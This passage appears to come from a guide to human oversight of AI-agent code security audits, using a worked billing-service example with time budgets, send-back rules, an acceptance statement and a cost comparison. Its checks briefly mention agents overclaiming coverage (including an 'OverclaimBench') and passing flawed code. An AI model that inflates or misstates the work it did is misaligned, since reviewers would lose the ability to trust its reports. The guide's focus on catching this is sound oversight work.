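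In a whole-repository audit, the reviewer can read only a few per cent of the code, so the main job is choosing what to read. The scope list, log and grid are worth the effort here because they help the reviewer choose.

### Eight hours for the billing service

Suppose that the machine work is finished before the reviewer's day starts. The agent has gone back over the 900 unread functions, including the last 30. A second open search is complete. A new session has examined the 45 blank cells where an attack could do serious harm, and has cited a line of code for each answer. The reviewer divides the day like this:

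| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Check the scope list, the exclusions and the results of the comparisons | 40 |
| Check the 33 serious gaps that a customer or stranger could exploit, at three minutes each | 100 |
| Read four critical entry points, about 50 lines each | 60 |
| Read 32 randomly chosen functions, about 380 lines | 115 |
| Go through the business rules with the service's owner | 30 |
| Open the reports and read 16 findings, at four minutes each | 65 |
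| Apply the decision rule and draft the statement | 30 |
| Breaks | 40 |

The reviewer spends 345 of the 440 working minutes, or 78%, looking for omissions. The reviewer checks 32 of the 376 clean functions that check access or handle money, passwords or personal data, and skips the other 68 functions in the weighted sample. The day's review therefore provides no sampling evidence about the rest of the code.

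The reviewer finds three flaws in this time. One of the 33 gaps leads to `set_refund_bank`, which the second search had already reported. The reviewer finds the second flaw, `charge_batch`, in the sample. The third is that a refund on a half-price voucher breaks the owner's rule that total refunds should never exceed total payments. Two of the three flaws are new, so together with the 16 findings from the two searches, there are now 18 confirmed flaws.

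Finding `charge_batch` also disrupts the schedule, because the reviewer now has to search for similar mistakes and read another 60 functions from the same group. Those functions total about 720 lines and take more than three and a half hours to read, so the reviewer can't accept the work that day. The next morning, a colleague takes over with a security brief but without the report or the reviewer's notes. Suppose the colleague finds nothing more.

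### What to send back and what to accept

| What the checks show | What to do |
|---|---|
| A function that the agent didn't read in full, an entry point without a verdict, a missing subagent log or an overclaim | Send it back to the agent |
| A blank cell where a customer or stranger could do serious harm | Send it back, then have a person check the answer |
| A flaw in code that the agent read and passed | Have a person look for similar flaws and read a larger sample |
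| A question about cryptography, timing, a business rule or a system outside the repository | Ask a specialist or the system's owner |
| A blank cell where the harm would be moderate or minor | Send it back if the budget allows, or accept the gap for a limited time |
| A confirmed flaw that could do serious harm | Fix it before accepting the review |

The reviewer should send back any gap that an agent can close with little effort, even if the risk is low. The third row needs a person because the same agent may misread the function again. No study establishes where these lines should fall, so the team should agree on them before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call a gap minor to meet a release deadline.

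Only someone who would have to answer for the harm should accept a gap. For the billing service, the owner could accept moderate and minor gaps, but only the head of security could accept one that might expose many customers' data or money. The agent can't accept any gap, and the reviewer shouldn't accept one alone, because the reviewer has an interest in finishing. Kamalı and colleagues also propose that people make the key decisions so that someone remains accountable, but they have not tested this proposal.

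Each acceptance needs an end date. It should also lapse if the code behind it changes.

### The acceptance statement

Professional auditors have useful conventions for reporting how much work went into an audit. *Anatomy of a report*, by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, shows a sample report whose cover gives the dates, the number of engineers (four) and the effort (10 person-weeks). The company considers effort the most important number for deciding how much weight to give a finding. An appendix lists which flaws the client has fixed and marks one as open with the risk accepted.

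7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2024), on a project called CoverDrop, describes a white-box test, in which the testers could see inside the system. They had reference builds of the Android and iOS apps and a reference server. These details help a reader judge which parts of the system the conclusions cover.

A review by an agent needs the same information, plus coverage in stated units and an estimate of what it missed. Here is a statement for the billing service:

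| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | All 400 files at commit `4e1f9c2`, containing 3,000 functions and 120 entry points. A person also reviewed the later changes that fix the flaws below. |
| Exclusions | 60 test files, which the build leaves out of the deployed service (A. Mensah). Third-party packages, which the platform team checks separately (N. Okafor). |
| Work done | Two independent searches by agents, further runs to close gaps, and 12 hours of human review. |
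| Coverage | Agents read all 3,000 functions in full and gave a verdict on every entry point. They examined 675 of 900 attack vectors (75%). |
| Flaws | We confirmed 18. Developers have fixed them all, and the attacks no longer work. |
| Estimated misses | The two searches suggest a total of about 20 flaws, which is probably too low. In a separate test, the agent found 14 of 20 planted flaws. People read 92 of 376 higher-risk functions that the agent had passed, and found one flaw. |
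| Open question | Can text entered by customers run as a formula in the accounts department's spreadsheets? A specialist will answer this before release. |
| Remaining risk | 225 attack vectors have no verdict. Agents will examine the 87 that could let customers or strangers do moderate harm within 30 days. The owner accepts the other 138 until the next major release. Serious flaws may remain in code that the agents read and misjudged. |
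| Decision | Accepted for this version only, once the specialist has answered the open question. N. Okafor, service owner. |

The statement lists the fixes separately because they create a version of the code that the agents never reviewed. It also leaves out the phrase "fully reviewed" because a quarter of the attack vectors have no verdict, even though function coverage is 100%.

### Whether this costs as much as a manual review

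For a small program, a team could read the code itself in the time it takes to build scope lists, process logs, fill in grids and plant flaws. But reading all 36,000 lines of the billing service at 200 lines an hour would take one person 180 hours. A team inspection would take about 790 person-hours at the median effort that Porter and colleagues measured.

The checks in the example took 12 hours of human review. If writing the scripts and running the planted-flaw test took another 48 hours, which is a guess, the total of 60 hours would be a third of the time needed for one manual reading of the code. On the same assumptions, a manual reading would take less time for any program under about 12,000 lines. If the team could reuse the scripts and the test result, the next review would need little more than 12 hours, and the break-even point would fall to about 2,400 lines. The team would also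 have to pay to run the agents.

A manual review would not remove the uncertainty either. Developers who reviewed their own code at the pace Kemerer and Paulk recommend still missed a large share of the defects.

The objection is weaker for steps that software can do, such as subtracting one list from another, matching log entries to lines of code or counting blank cells. Scoring all the runs in OverclaimBench by hand would hardly have been practical. Software is less reliable at deciding whether an agent's reason is correct, since models that check such reasons still accept some false ones. The reviewer also has to decide, without relying on software, whether 200 support staff should be able to see customers' bank details.

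No published study appears to have timed a whole process like this one or compared it with a manual review of the same code. Researchers also don't know how much the extra records help. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which examines pull requests written with AI, calls for tests of whether each kind of evidence, such as validation logs or records of the reasons behind a change, improves a review or just shifts the uncertainty to the reviewer.

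A team can collect some of this evidence itself by recording how long each step takes and which step exposes each confirmed flaw. In the example, reading 32 functions took 115 minutes and exposed `charge_batch`, while half an hour with the owner exposed the voucher refund. One review isn't enough to draw conclusions from, but after about ten the team would have some basis for moving time between steps.
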